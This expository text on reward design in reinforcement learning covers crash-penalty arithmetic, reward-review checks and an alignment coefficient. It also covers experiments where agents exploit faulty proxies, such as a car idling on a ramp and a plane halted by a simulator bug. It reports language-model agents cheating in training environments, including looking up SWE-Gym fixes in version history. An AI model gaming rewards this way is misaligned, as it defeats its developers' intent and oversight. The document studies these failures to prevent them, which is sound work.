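Suppose a reward function gives an agent +100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying idle and −100 for a crash. Driving and staying idle have the same expected reward when the probability of completing the trip, p, is 0.5, which means one completed trip per crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, driving is worth at least as much as staying idle at up to one crash per 15 km. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the break-even p rises to about 0.990, or 100 completed trips per crash, and the limit becomes one crash per 1,005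 km.

Only two of the nine driving rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. The intersection reward of Isele and colleagues breaks even between driving and staying parked at p = 0.83, or one crash per 0.11 km. That distance is short partly because each crossing is only about 20 metres long, but a crash on every sixth crossing is still far too many. The reward from LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers, including a rough figure for a drunk 16 to 17 year old. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's. Even the LeTS-Drive reward would rank a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the teenager above one that stays parked.

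By that ratio, the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km, so the penalty of 10,000 in the example is still too lenient. To match the teenager, the penalty would have to be about 20,000, or 200 times the reward for a completed trip. The estimate assumes that drinking multiplies crash risk by 37, so matching a sober driver of the same age would require a penalty of around 700,000. Knox and colleagues treat the two figures as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since it bans drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive.

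Training software may clip such large numbers, which means limiting every reward to a fixed range. Knox warns about this in his slides. If the range is −1 to 1, then +100 and −10,000 become +1 and −1, and a crash every 15 km is again acceptable under the reward function.

If the payoff term is missing, so that a completed trip earns 0 like an idle one, the same calculation puts the indifference point at p = 1. Under that reward, any imperfect car scores worse driving than parked, and a perfect one only ties. Someone who compared rewards only by kilometres per crash would pick this one as the safest, so the reviewer needs an upper limit on caution as well as a lower one. The hospital, for example, values a bump at ten deliveries, so it accepts one bump for every ten deliveries. A penalty of 100 allows only one bump per hundred deliveries, and any speed above 0.1 m/s then scores worse than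 leaving the cart in its bay.

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that strict limits can leave a beginner agent stuck on the policy of not moving. Suppose the agent crashes on half of its trips and earns 100 on each of the others. With a crash penalty of 10,000, it can expect −4,950 per trip. With a penalty of 50, it can expect +25 and would keep practising.

They reply that this confuses the task with the method of learning it. How large a penalty it takes to stop a car from driving depends on how well the car currently drives, but the true reward describes what people want and shouldn't change with the car's skill. They would set the true penalty to match the level of risk people accept. Training could then start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that grows to its true value as the car improves. This seems right in principle, but they leave demonstrating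 it to future work.

### The other five checks

Reward shaping is unsafe if it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

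Describing the return in words is a quick way to spot bad shaping or a missing payoff. Knox's slides use a robot that has to reach a goal on a grid. If it gets −1 per step until it arrives, the return is minus the time taken, which is what the designer cares about. If it gets +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for other steps, the return is the number of steps towards the goal, and the robot can get a higher return by going back and forth than by arriving. For the bump-only cart, the return is minus ten times the number of bumps, which doesn't count deliveries.

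Redundant attributes count the same outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both include damage to the car, so the reward may penalize that damage more than the designer intended. If the reward already favors caution, this makes the agent more passive. If the cart's reward subtracted 10 for each bump and another 10 for repairing the same damage, the total penalty would double and the cart's best speed would halve.

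The check for loopholes starts from odd behaviour that someone has seen, so it mostly has to wait for a trained agent. Before training, a reviewer can only guess at loopholes.

Trial-and-error design means training an agent, adjusting the reward if the result is unsatisfactory, and repeating. All eight groups of researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92 percent of the 24 experts in a survey included in Knox's slides. Trial-and-error design is a warning sign because the final reward may suit only the algorithm and setting the designer used.

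The last check is whether the description of the task is complete. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the time step, the conditions that end a run and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. These details can determine which run scores best. In the reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 for driving through a roundabout, the agent loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, and a run ends after 50 seconds or at a collision. An agent that stands still for the whole run therefore loses 50 points, while one that crashes at once loses about 11.

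Discounting can also make a payoff negligible even when the reward function includes it. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as part of the learning method. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the most common value in their review, and ten steps per second, a reward of 100 for arriving after one minute is worth only about 0.24 at the start, so it will hardly affect what the agent learns.

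### Putting a number on the agreement

Comparing preference orderings gives a list of right and wrong pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, condense that list into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, the reward ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

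σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the driving example, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth item is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash, so its expected return is 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, whereas most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

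The coefficient can mislead when the reward omits the payoff. If the designer deletes the 10 points for success, the gamble's expected return becomes −5, so the reward correctly ranks it below staying parked. Success and idleness tie at 0, and the other five pairs are right. The coefficient rises to 5/√30, or about 0.91, although the car no longer has any reason to move. Adding a slow but completed trip to the list lowers it only to 0.84. The two faulty cart rewards in the table above both score 0, one because it favours idleness and the other because it favours recklessness. A reviewer should therefore check which pairs disagree or tie, as well as the coefficient.

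Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose the better of two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their average reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. Most preferred having the chart, and one participant said it showed exactly which runs were out of order.

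The study's conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure that later decided which reward was better, so it contained no human error, and the study did not count the time needed to produce a ranking. In this small world, 12 runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but only if the 12 were of different kinds. If every run comes from the same part of the task, the coefficient can fail to reflect misalignment elsewhere.

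In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder problem of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20 percent otherwise. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The study assumed that the eight features were enough to express the goal, so it doesn't show whether the coefficient would help anyone notice a missing feature.

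The runs can be invented. Shi and Knox liken choosing between invented outcomes to a game of "would you rather". Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also learn weights from comparisons of imagined runs, many of which may be physically impossible. They leave open whether people can judge such runs sensibly.

### Checking against runs from a real agent

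A reward function that correctly ranks success above failure can still reinforce some failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a chest, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot. Before this training, the robot's successes scored 0.64 on average, and runs in which it opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most attempts made no progress. Training raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but it also increased the share of runs that opened the wrong drawer from 14 to 25 percent.

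The explanation assumes a common kind of training that penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each run's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where r is the run's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above that of the runs it competes with. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above the average, so it became more common.

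A reward function can be checked without any training. The reviewer runs the starting policy, labels each result, scores it with the reward and looks for bad outcomes that score higher than the results they are compared with. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, seven of them made in advance, but the studies covered only two tasks. The same reasoning applies to a cart whose reward only penalizes bumps. A clumsy cart collects penalties on most shifts, so an idle shift scores above average, and training should make idle shifts more common.

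For language-model agents, *Signed RL Environments* (2026) requires each task's reward to be checked against hand-scored runs before the task is released. The reward must give 1 to two honest solutions and 0 to each of several cheats written in advance. A designer worried about passive agents could include among the cheats a run in which the agent does nothing.

### Runs that nobody imagined

All these checks can find a flaw only if someone thinks of the run that exposes it, or if the starting policy happens to produce that run. The CoastRunners reward would probably have passed the four-run test, because a boat that races well hits more targets than a slow, idle or wrecked one. The test would have revealed the problem only if someone had thought to include a boat that circles in a lagoon.

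*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repeated rounds of screening before training, in which agents tried to cheat in each environment. The developers still audited runs throughout training, because a policy may discover shortcuts as it changes. Confirmed cheating continued, but in fewer than 2 percent of runs.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) also audited its environments before launch, but reports that "the real test came during training". It later merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some of the faults were in public environments released by other researchers. In SWE-Gym, which asks an agent to repair software, the agent could look up the correct repair in the project's version history.

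## What trained agents did when the reward left something out

Reviewing a reward function on paper can predict which of two runs it favours, but not which runs an agent will find. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks, then trained agents on proxies with known faults. They could compute both rewards, so they could measure how much true reward the agents lost by following the proxy.

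### Nine faulty rewards

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars on a highway. The rest follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get close to the car in front. In one version, cars merge from a ramp, and in another, the road narrows from four lanes to one. The pandemic task simulates an outbreak in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. It can then tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. In the glucose task, the agent doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and destroys enemies.

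Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three classes. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept, which they call "ontological", captures the same idea with a different measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with too narrow a scope measures only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

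| Task and true reward | Fault in the proxy | Class | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commute time | wrong concept | yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | narrow scope | yes, abruptly |
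| Pandemic: health, economy, political cost | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | wrong concept | yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid: points, smooth movement | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | wrong concept | no |
| Glucose: low cost to the patient | uses medical risk instead of cost | wrong concept | yes, gradually |

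This scheme has no separate class for omissions. Ignoring political cost counts as a wrong concept, although one could equally call it a misweighting with a weight of zero.

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but under five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at some size, while the proxy reward jumped and the agent began to behave in a visibly different way. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop, and would have mispredicted the larger networks' true reward by extending the trend.

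Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than using a bigger network. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they increased testing in the pandemic task, which gave the agent better information, the true reward fell slightly.

### What the agents did

The clearest of the abrupt changes happened on the highway ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp, so traffic on the main road didn't have to slow down for it. Because the cars on the main road far outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

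An invented example shows how average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse. Suppose ten cars each have 1 km to go. If one of them merges and everyone slows to 15 m/s, the average speed is 15 m/s and the average trip takes 67 seconds. If that car waits on the ramp while the other nine drive at 20 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s, but if it waits ten minutes before driving off, the average trip takes 110 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed by only a tenth, but it adds to the average trip time for as long as it waits. For the car on the ramp, the speed reward worked much like a penalty for slowing the others, so its best choice was to stay still.

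In the pandemic task, the agent's reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network tightened the rules earlier in the outbreak than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use and the average strictness of the rules low, so it did well on everything the proxy reward measured. Pan and colleagues regard the policy as politically costly because strict rules can cause unrest when people see few signs of infection. Someone less worried about unrest could reasonably prefer the larger network's policy, so whether it counts as worse depends on the political term the researchers put in the true reward.

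In the insulin case, whether the result counts as a failure depends even more on whose objective is used. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of a dangerous episode of low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced this risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, using average figures of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. The extra insulin prevented fewer visits than that, so the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall. A patient whose insurer pays for insulin might still choose the larger networks' treatment.

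This proxy contained only a penalty, yet it made the agent more active. Blood sugar, like the balanced pole, doesn't stay in a safe range by itself, so the agent had to act to avoid the penalty. The reward didn't account for when more treatment stopped being worth the money.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, fired less, survived much longer and gained points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level while the simulator keeps running, and they earned a high pacifist reward without flying anywhere. The table still counts the proxy as harmless because the true reward did not fall as networks grew, so that label does not rule out individual agents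 that do nothing.

### Harmless faults and misleading correlations

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that used a wrong concept or a narrow scope. This fits the earlier example of the hospital cart, which still did useful work when its bump penalty was twice the right size. A misweighted term still gives the agent some incentive to act correctly, which a missing term does not. However, nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a rule, and those that did not lower the true reward may still do so under conditions that Pan and colleagues did not try. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

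They also checked whether the harmful proxies simply had little to do with the true reward. For a given network size, they took one version of the agent from the first one percent of training and another from the point where its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true returns. Only one of the harmful pairings, average speed in place of commute time at the merge, had a negative correlation. Most of the others had a clearly positive correlation that dropped during training but stayed high, even though the true reward had fallen.

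This is possible because the correlation is measured across runs of a single policy, and training replaces that policy. For example, when the hospital cart's reward counts only bumps, slowing the cart to 0.5 m/s raises both the reward and the true value of a shift, but slowing it further raises only the reward. A high correlation in current data is therefore weak evidence of which policy a capable agent will learn.

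### Trying to detect a bad policy

Because nobody can regularly observe the true reward in many real tasks, Pan and colleagues looked for a way to spot bad policies without it. They gathered 74 trained policies from the traffic and pandemic tasks, and one researcher used the true reward to label each policy acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. For each proxy they also chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and found decent but not outstanding.

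Their detectors measure how far an unknown policy departs from the trusted one. They run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compare how likely each policy is to take each possible action in that situation. Two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, turn each comparison into a number. The detector then takes either the mean of these numbers over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

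| Task and fault | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, narrow scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

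Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. Their basic weakness is that they measure a policy's distance from a decent, trusted policy, and a policy can be far from the trusted one because it is better. How a detector combines the distances from each step probably matters too. The bad pandemic policy differs mainly in when it tightens the rules, which may affect only a few days of a 200-day run. A mean would dilute those days, while the range would pick them out. The range may have done badly on the narrow-scope task because a policy that differs from the trusted one by a steady amount has a high mean distance but a small range.

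The percentages are also less precise than they look. The first row has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 81 percent means 17 correct pairs out of only 21. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers might add a detector to the training objective to discourage bad behaviour, but warn that the agent would then optimise against the detector too. Researchers have since tested other repairs in the same simulators.

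### Molecules that nobody can make

Drug design provides separate evidence, because chemists can check a proposed molecule by trying to make it. A generator program proposes molecules, a scoring function predicts how useful each would be, and the generator adjusts its proposals to raise the score. Not all generators use reinforcement learning, but they all maximise a proxy for usefulness, and that proxy often leaves out whether anyone can synthesise the molecule.

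In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) described and reran an experiment that Renz and colleagues published in 2019. Renz's group took three public datasets of several hundred molecules, each labelled as active or inactive against a protein. They split each dataset in half, trained a model on one half to predict activity, and used its score as the reward for molecule generators. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. A truly active molecule should score well on all three models. As the generators worked, the reward score climbed, but the control scores stalled at much lower values and sometimes fell.

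Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the reward model. Langevin and colleagues found a different explanation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset and scored those molecules, which no generator had produced. In one dataset, the best of them scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the reward model but below 0.2 on the control model, which was trained on the other half of the data. Because the two models' scores already differed, a generator would have produced a gap between them even without exploiting the reward model. On two tasks where the models' scores matched beforehand, the gap largely disappeared.

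The molecules were still poor. Even on those two tasks, one generator produced structures with the same ring repeated over and over and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no chemist would consider for a drug. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the two problems are largely independent. Predicting activity more accurately corrects an error in something the reward already measures, but does not add an attribute that the reward leaves out.

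Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, measured what happens when the score ignores whether a molecule can be made. They used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to ingredients that are for sale. They counted a molecule as makeable if the program found a route within a minute, using ingredients that cost at most $100 per gram. By this test, 68 percent of the molecules in ChEMBL, a large database of biologically relevant compounds, were makeable. The share was about the same for generators that only imitated such a database. When generators that started from ChEMBL maximised a score on the harder design tasks, only 30.2 percent of their top 100 molecules were makeable, and on some tasks none were. Maximising the score reduced makeability more than using a generator did.

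Gao and Coley then multiplied the score by a simple estimate of how easy the molecule is to make, based on how common its fragments are. The makeable share rose from 30.2 to 80.2 percent. An estimate that a neural network had learned from reaction data raised it only to 55.4 percent. On some tasks the best molecule's score fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the higher score was of little use if nobody could make the molecule and test it. They caution that a route found by ASKCOS is neither necessary nor sufficient for a molecule to be makeable in a laboratory.

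Researchers were still losing candidates to this problem in 2025. According to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*, a team led by James Collins generated about 7 million candidates against gonorrhoea, screened them by computer and asked synthesis companies whether they could make 80 of the best. The companies could make only two. One of these worked well in mice, so the predictions of activity may still have been useful. In the team's second search, for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, the researchers made and tested 22 of about 90 finalists, and six were strongly active.

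Simple estimates of synthesizability have also proved to be weak proxies. *Controllable 3D Molecular Generation for Structure-Based Drug Design Through Bayesian Flow Networks* (2025) reports that a route-planning program succeeded less than half the time for models whose molecules had good accessibility scores. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) reports that such scores can be unreliable for unfamiliar kinds of molecule and often don't reflect the cost of synthesis. An optimiser is likely to produce those unfamiliar molecules.

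*Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) reviews the two main approaches researchers now take to generating molecules that can be made. One leaves the generator unrestricted and includes synthesizability in its reward, often by running a route planner on each molecule. The other restricts the generator to known ingredients and reactions. *Navigating Route Latent Space for Synthesizable Molecular Design* (Li, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) compared searching freely over molecules with searching over synthesis routes made from about 270,000 purchasable ingredients and 115 types of reaction. Both searches used the same method and scored molecules by how well they fitted a protein in simulation. A separate route planner, AiZynthFinder, found a route for 28 percent of the top molecules from the free search and 91 percent from the search over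 routes. The main score was slightly higher in the search over routes, at 0.96 compared with 0.94. With a second search method, the share of molecules with a route rose from 24 to 89 percent, and the score fell from 0.92 to 0.91.

Limiting the search cannot raise the best possible score, but each search could score only 1,000 molecules per task, and a well-organised space is easier to search within that limit. The 91 percent reported for Li and colleagues partly measures how well two programs agree. RxnFlow, an earlier method in the same comparison, builds every molecule from purchasable ingredients by known reactions, yet AiZynthFinder found routes for only 19 percent of RxnFlow's top molecules. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) attributes such mismatches to differences in the programs' reaction rules. No chemist has yet tested Li and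 colleagues' results in a laboratory.

An earlier version of *SyntheMol-RL* scored molecules only on antibacterial activity. Its designs could be made, and six of the 58 that the team synthesised were potent, but only two of those six dissolved well enough in water for safety tests in animals. The team noticed the omission only after making the molecules and trying to use them. Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) added solubility to the reward in the new version, which used reinforcement learning to search 46 billion compounds that should be easy to make. They synthesised 79 of its designs, and 13 strongly inhibited *Staphylococcus aureus*. One of these stopped the growth of a drug-resistant strain in infected wounds in mice.

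### How to recognise the failure

The most useful warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while output stays flat or falls. Output must be counted separately from the reward, for example as the number of cars that leave the ramp, deliveries a cart completes or compounds a chemist manages to make. On the ramp, average speed was at its highest after the car stopped merging, and counting the cars that left the ramp would have exposed the problem within one run.

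It also helps to compare the two numbers before training, because Langevin and colleagues showed that a gap may come from a poor measurement rather than from anything the agent has learned. Because the true reward can drop abruptly, a good count for a small network or a short training run doesn't guarantee one for a larger network or a longer run. The designer has to count again after each change.

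Another sign that a reward leaves something out is behaviour at the edge of the allowed range. The merging car had a speed of zero, the pacifist plane never left the start of the level, and the bump-only cart crawled at its minimum of 0.05 m/s. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts this pattern, since the agent keeps giving up whatever the reward ignores until it reaches a limit. A designer can plot every setting that the agent controls and look for values that stay at the minimum or maximum for most of a run. Molecules have no such settings, but their structures can be extreme in a similar way. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, a review, lists overloaded frameworks and unstable groups of atoms among the typical products of unconstrained generators. An extreme value is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a fault. For example,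 a delivery van on an empty motorway should drive at the speed limit.

Counting an agent's output won't reveal a problem if the count leaves out the same thing as the reward. The larger insulin networks kept lowering the patient's risk, so a clinic that counted dangerous episodes would have seen steady improvement. The loss appeared only when Pan and colleagues added up the price of the insulin.

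## How to add the missing term

Once the designer of the hospital cart knows that the reward ignores deliveries, they must decide how to combine deliveries with bumps. They can add the two with weights, maximise one while limiting the other, or multiply them. Each method requires a different number, and a wrong number does less harm in some methods than in others.

### Weighted sums

The simplest repair adds a payoff term to the penalty. Suppose the cart earns w for each delivery and loses 1 for each bump. At speed v, its return for a shift is

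40wv − 4v²,

which peaks at v = 5w, as long as that speed is between 0.05 and 1.5 m/s. The hospital values a bump at ten deliveries, so the right weight is 0.1, which gives 0.5 m/s and a true value of 10. With w = 0.02, the cart drives at 0.1 m/s and a shift is worth only 3.6. With w = 0.3, it drives at full speed and a shift is worth −30. The bump-only cart was at least worth 1.9, so adding the missing term with a bad weight can be worse than leaving it out.

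A weight sets the relative value of unlike things, and people often don't know what it should be. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to find weights by searching. Their agent, a character in a simulated arena, had to reach a goal while following three rules: look at a marker 90 percent of the time, stay off lava 99 percent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. The reward function added reward for progress and arrival, and subtracted a weight for every step that broke a rule. The researchers tried seven weights per rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

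With the marker rule alone, many of the seven weights worked. With the marker and lava rules, only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed both and still navigated well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. The agent ignored a rule if its weight was too low and neglected the goal if it was too high. A finer grid or longer training might have found a good combination, but each extra rule multiplies the number of training runs by seven.

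### Limits instead of prices

The hospital may find it easier to limit the number of bumps than to choose w. If it allows at most one bump per shift, the cart maximises deliveries subject to 4v² ≤ 1, so it drives at 0.5 m/s, which is the best speed.

Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, with a single reward to maximise. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the task is to

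maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to solve it puts the cost back into the reward at an adjustable price, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent trains for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost. The program then measures the cost and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never below zero.

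With a penalty weight of λ, the cart's best speed is 5/λ, up to its maximum of 1.5 m/s. The table shows what happens if η is 1 and the cart finds the best speed before each update.

| Updates so far | Price of a bump, λ | Speed (m/s) | Bumps per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 8.56 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 8.93 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| many | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

The multiplier on bumps settles at 10, which is the true harm of a bump measured in deliveries. It settles there only because one bump per shift is the right limit. If the hospital allowed two, the multiplier would settle at about 7.1, and the designer could ask whether a bump is really only as bad as losing seven deliveries. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a similar adjustment in a language model trained to be helpful within a limit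 on harmfulness. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once it complied.

A designer who already has a bump-only reward can also keep it and add a floor on deliveries, so that the cart minimizes bumps while making at least 20 deliveries. The best speed is again 0.5 m/s. The multiplier is now the penalty for each missed delivery, and it settles at 0.1 bumps, which is the correct w from the weighted sum. A floor works well for a missing payoff because a parked cart cannot meet it.

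Roy and colleagues' reward already had a payoff term, but they found that they also needed to require a minimum success rate. Their agent could do the task while following any one of five rules. When they imposed all five at once, it followed the rules but failed to do the task. The agent could not easily reach a better policy without breaking rules along the way, and their method gave the main reward very little weight while it was still breaking some. They then required the agent to reach its goal in 99 percent of runs, and it learned to do the task while following all five rules. It learned much faster when the multiplier for this requirement also raised the weight of the main reward.

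A limit can also be impossible to meet. If the hospital demanded no bumps at all, λ would keep rising and the cart would crawl at its minimum speed. Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, so they rescaled the multipliers to keep them bounded. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that the agent may be unable to satisfy the constraint.

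Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should use constraints for any requirement that must be met. One of their tests, on a classifier rather than an agent, required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70 percent. The 14 smallest left it between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes over the same range hit the target. Accuracy was then 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. They also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because anyone can see when a developer relaxes it, whereas lowering a weight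 can pass for routine tuning.

They would still use weights for preferences that have no clear threshold. Suppose the corridors become busier and the cart has twice as many bumps at every speed. The limit of one bump now holds it to 0.35 m/s, and a shift is worth 4.1. The weighted reward with w = 0.1 slows it to 0.25 m/s, where a shift is worth 5, the best possible. If the only harm from a bump is the loss of ten deliveries, the weighted reward is the better repair. If a safety rule allows at most one bump per shift, the limit is better however busy the corridors are.

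### Products

A product is high only when all its factors are high. Suppose the cart's reward for a shift is

deliveries × (1 − bumps/2).

A parked cart gets 0 because it delivers nothing, and a cart that bumps into things twice also gets 0. The best speed is about 0.41 m/s, which earns a reward of 9.7 per shift. The designer doesn't need to set an exchange rate between deliveries and bumps, because the best speed is the same whether each delivery counts as 1 or as 100. But the designer still has to choose the number of bumps at which the reward reaches zero. Choosing three instead of two would have made the best speed exactly 0.5 m/s.

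The next table shows the true value of a shift if the designer picks half or twice the right number.

| Form of the reward | Right number | Value at half that number | Value at twice that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.1 per delivery | 7.5 | 0 |
| Constraint | at most 1 bump | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Product | zero reward at 3 bumps | 9.1 | 8.3 |

An error in choosing the number affects the cart's speed most under the weighted sum, because speed is proportional to w there but grows only with the square root of the chosen number under the other two rewards. This order follows from the formula for bumps, and a different task could reverse it.

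Product rewards also have drawbacks. The cart receives its reward only at the end of the shift, which makes it harder to credit individual actions. Two negative factors also multiply to a positive number. If the delivery score could fall below zero, for instance because the hospital deducts lost parcels, a shift with many lost parcels and many bumps would earn a high reward. The designer can prevent this by setting negative factors to zero, but then all shifts with two or more bumps score the same, and a cart gets no credit for reducing its bumps from nine to three. Some developers of language models also use product rewards.

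### A compromise that no weights pick

Suppose the cart serves two wards, east and west, and can follow one of three policies. It can make ten deliveries to the east ward only, ten to the west ward only, or four to each. The third policy makes fewer deliveries in total because driving between the wards takes time. The scores are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

If east deliveries have a weight of a and west deliveries have a weight of b, both positive, the one-ward policies earn 10a and 10b, and the compromise earns 4a + 4b. The larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average, 5a + 5b, which is more than 4a + 4b, so no choice of weights makes the cart serve both wards.

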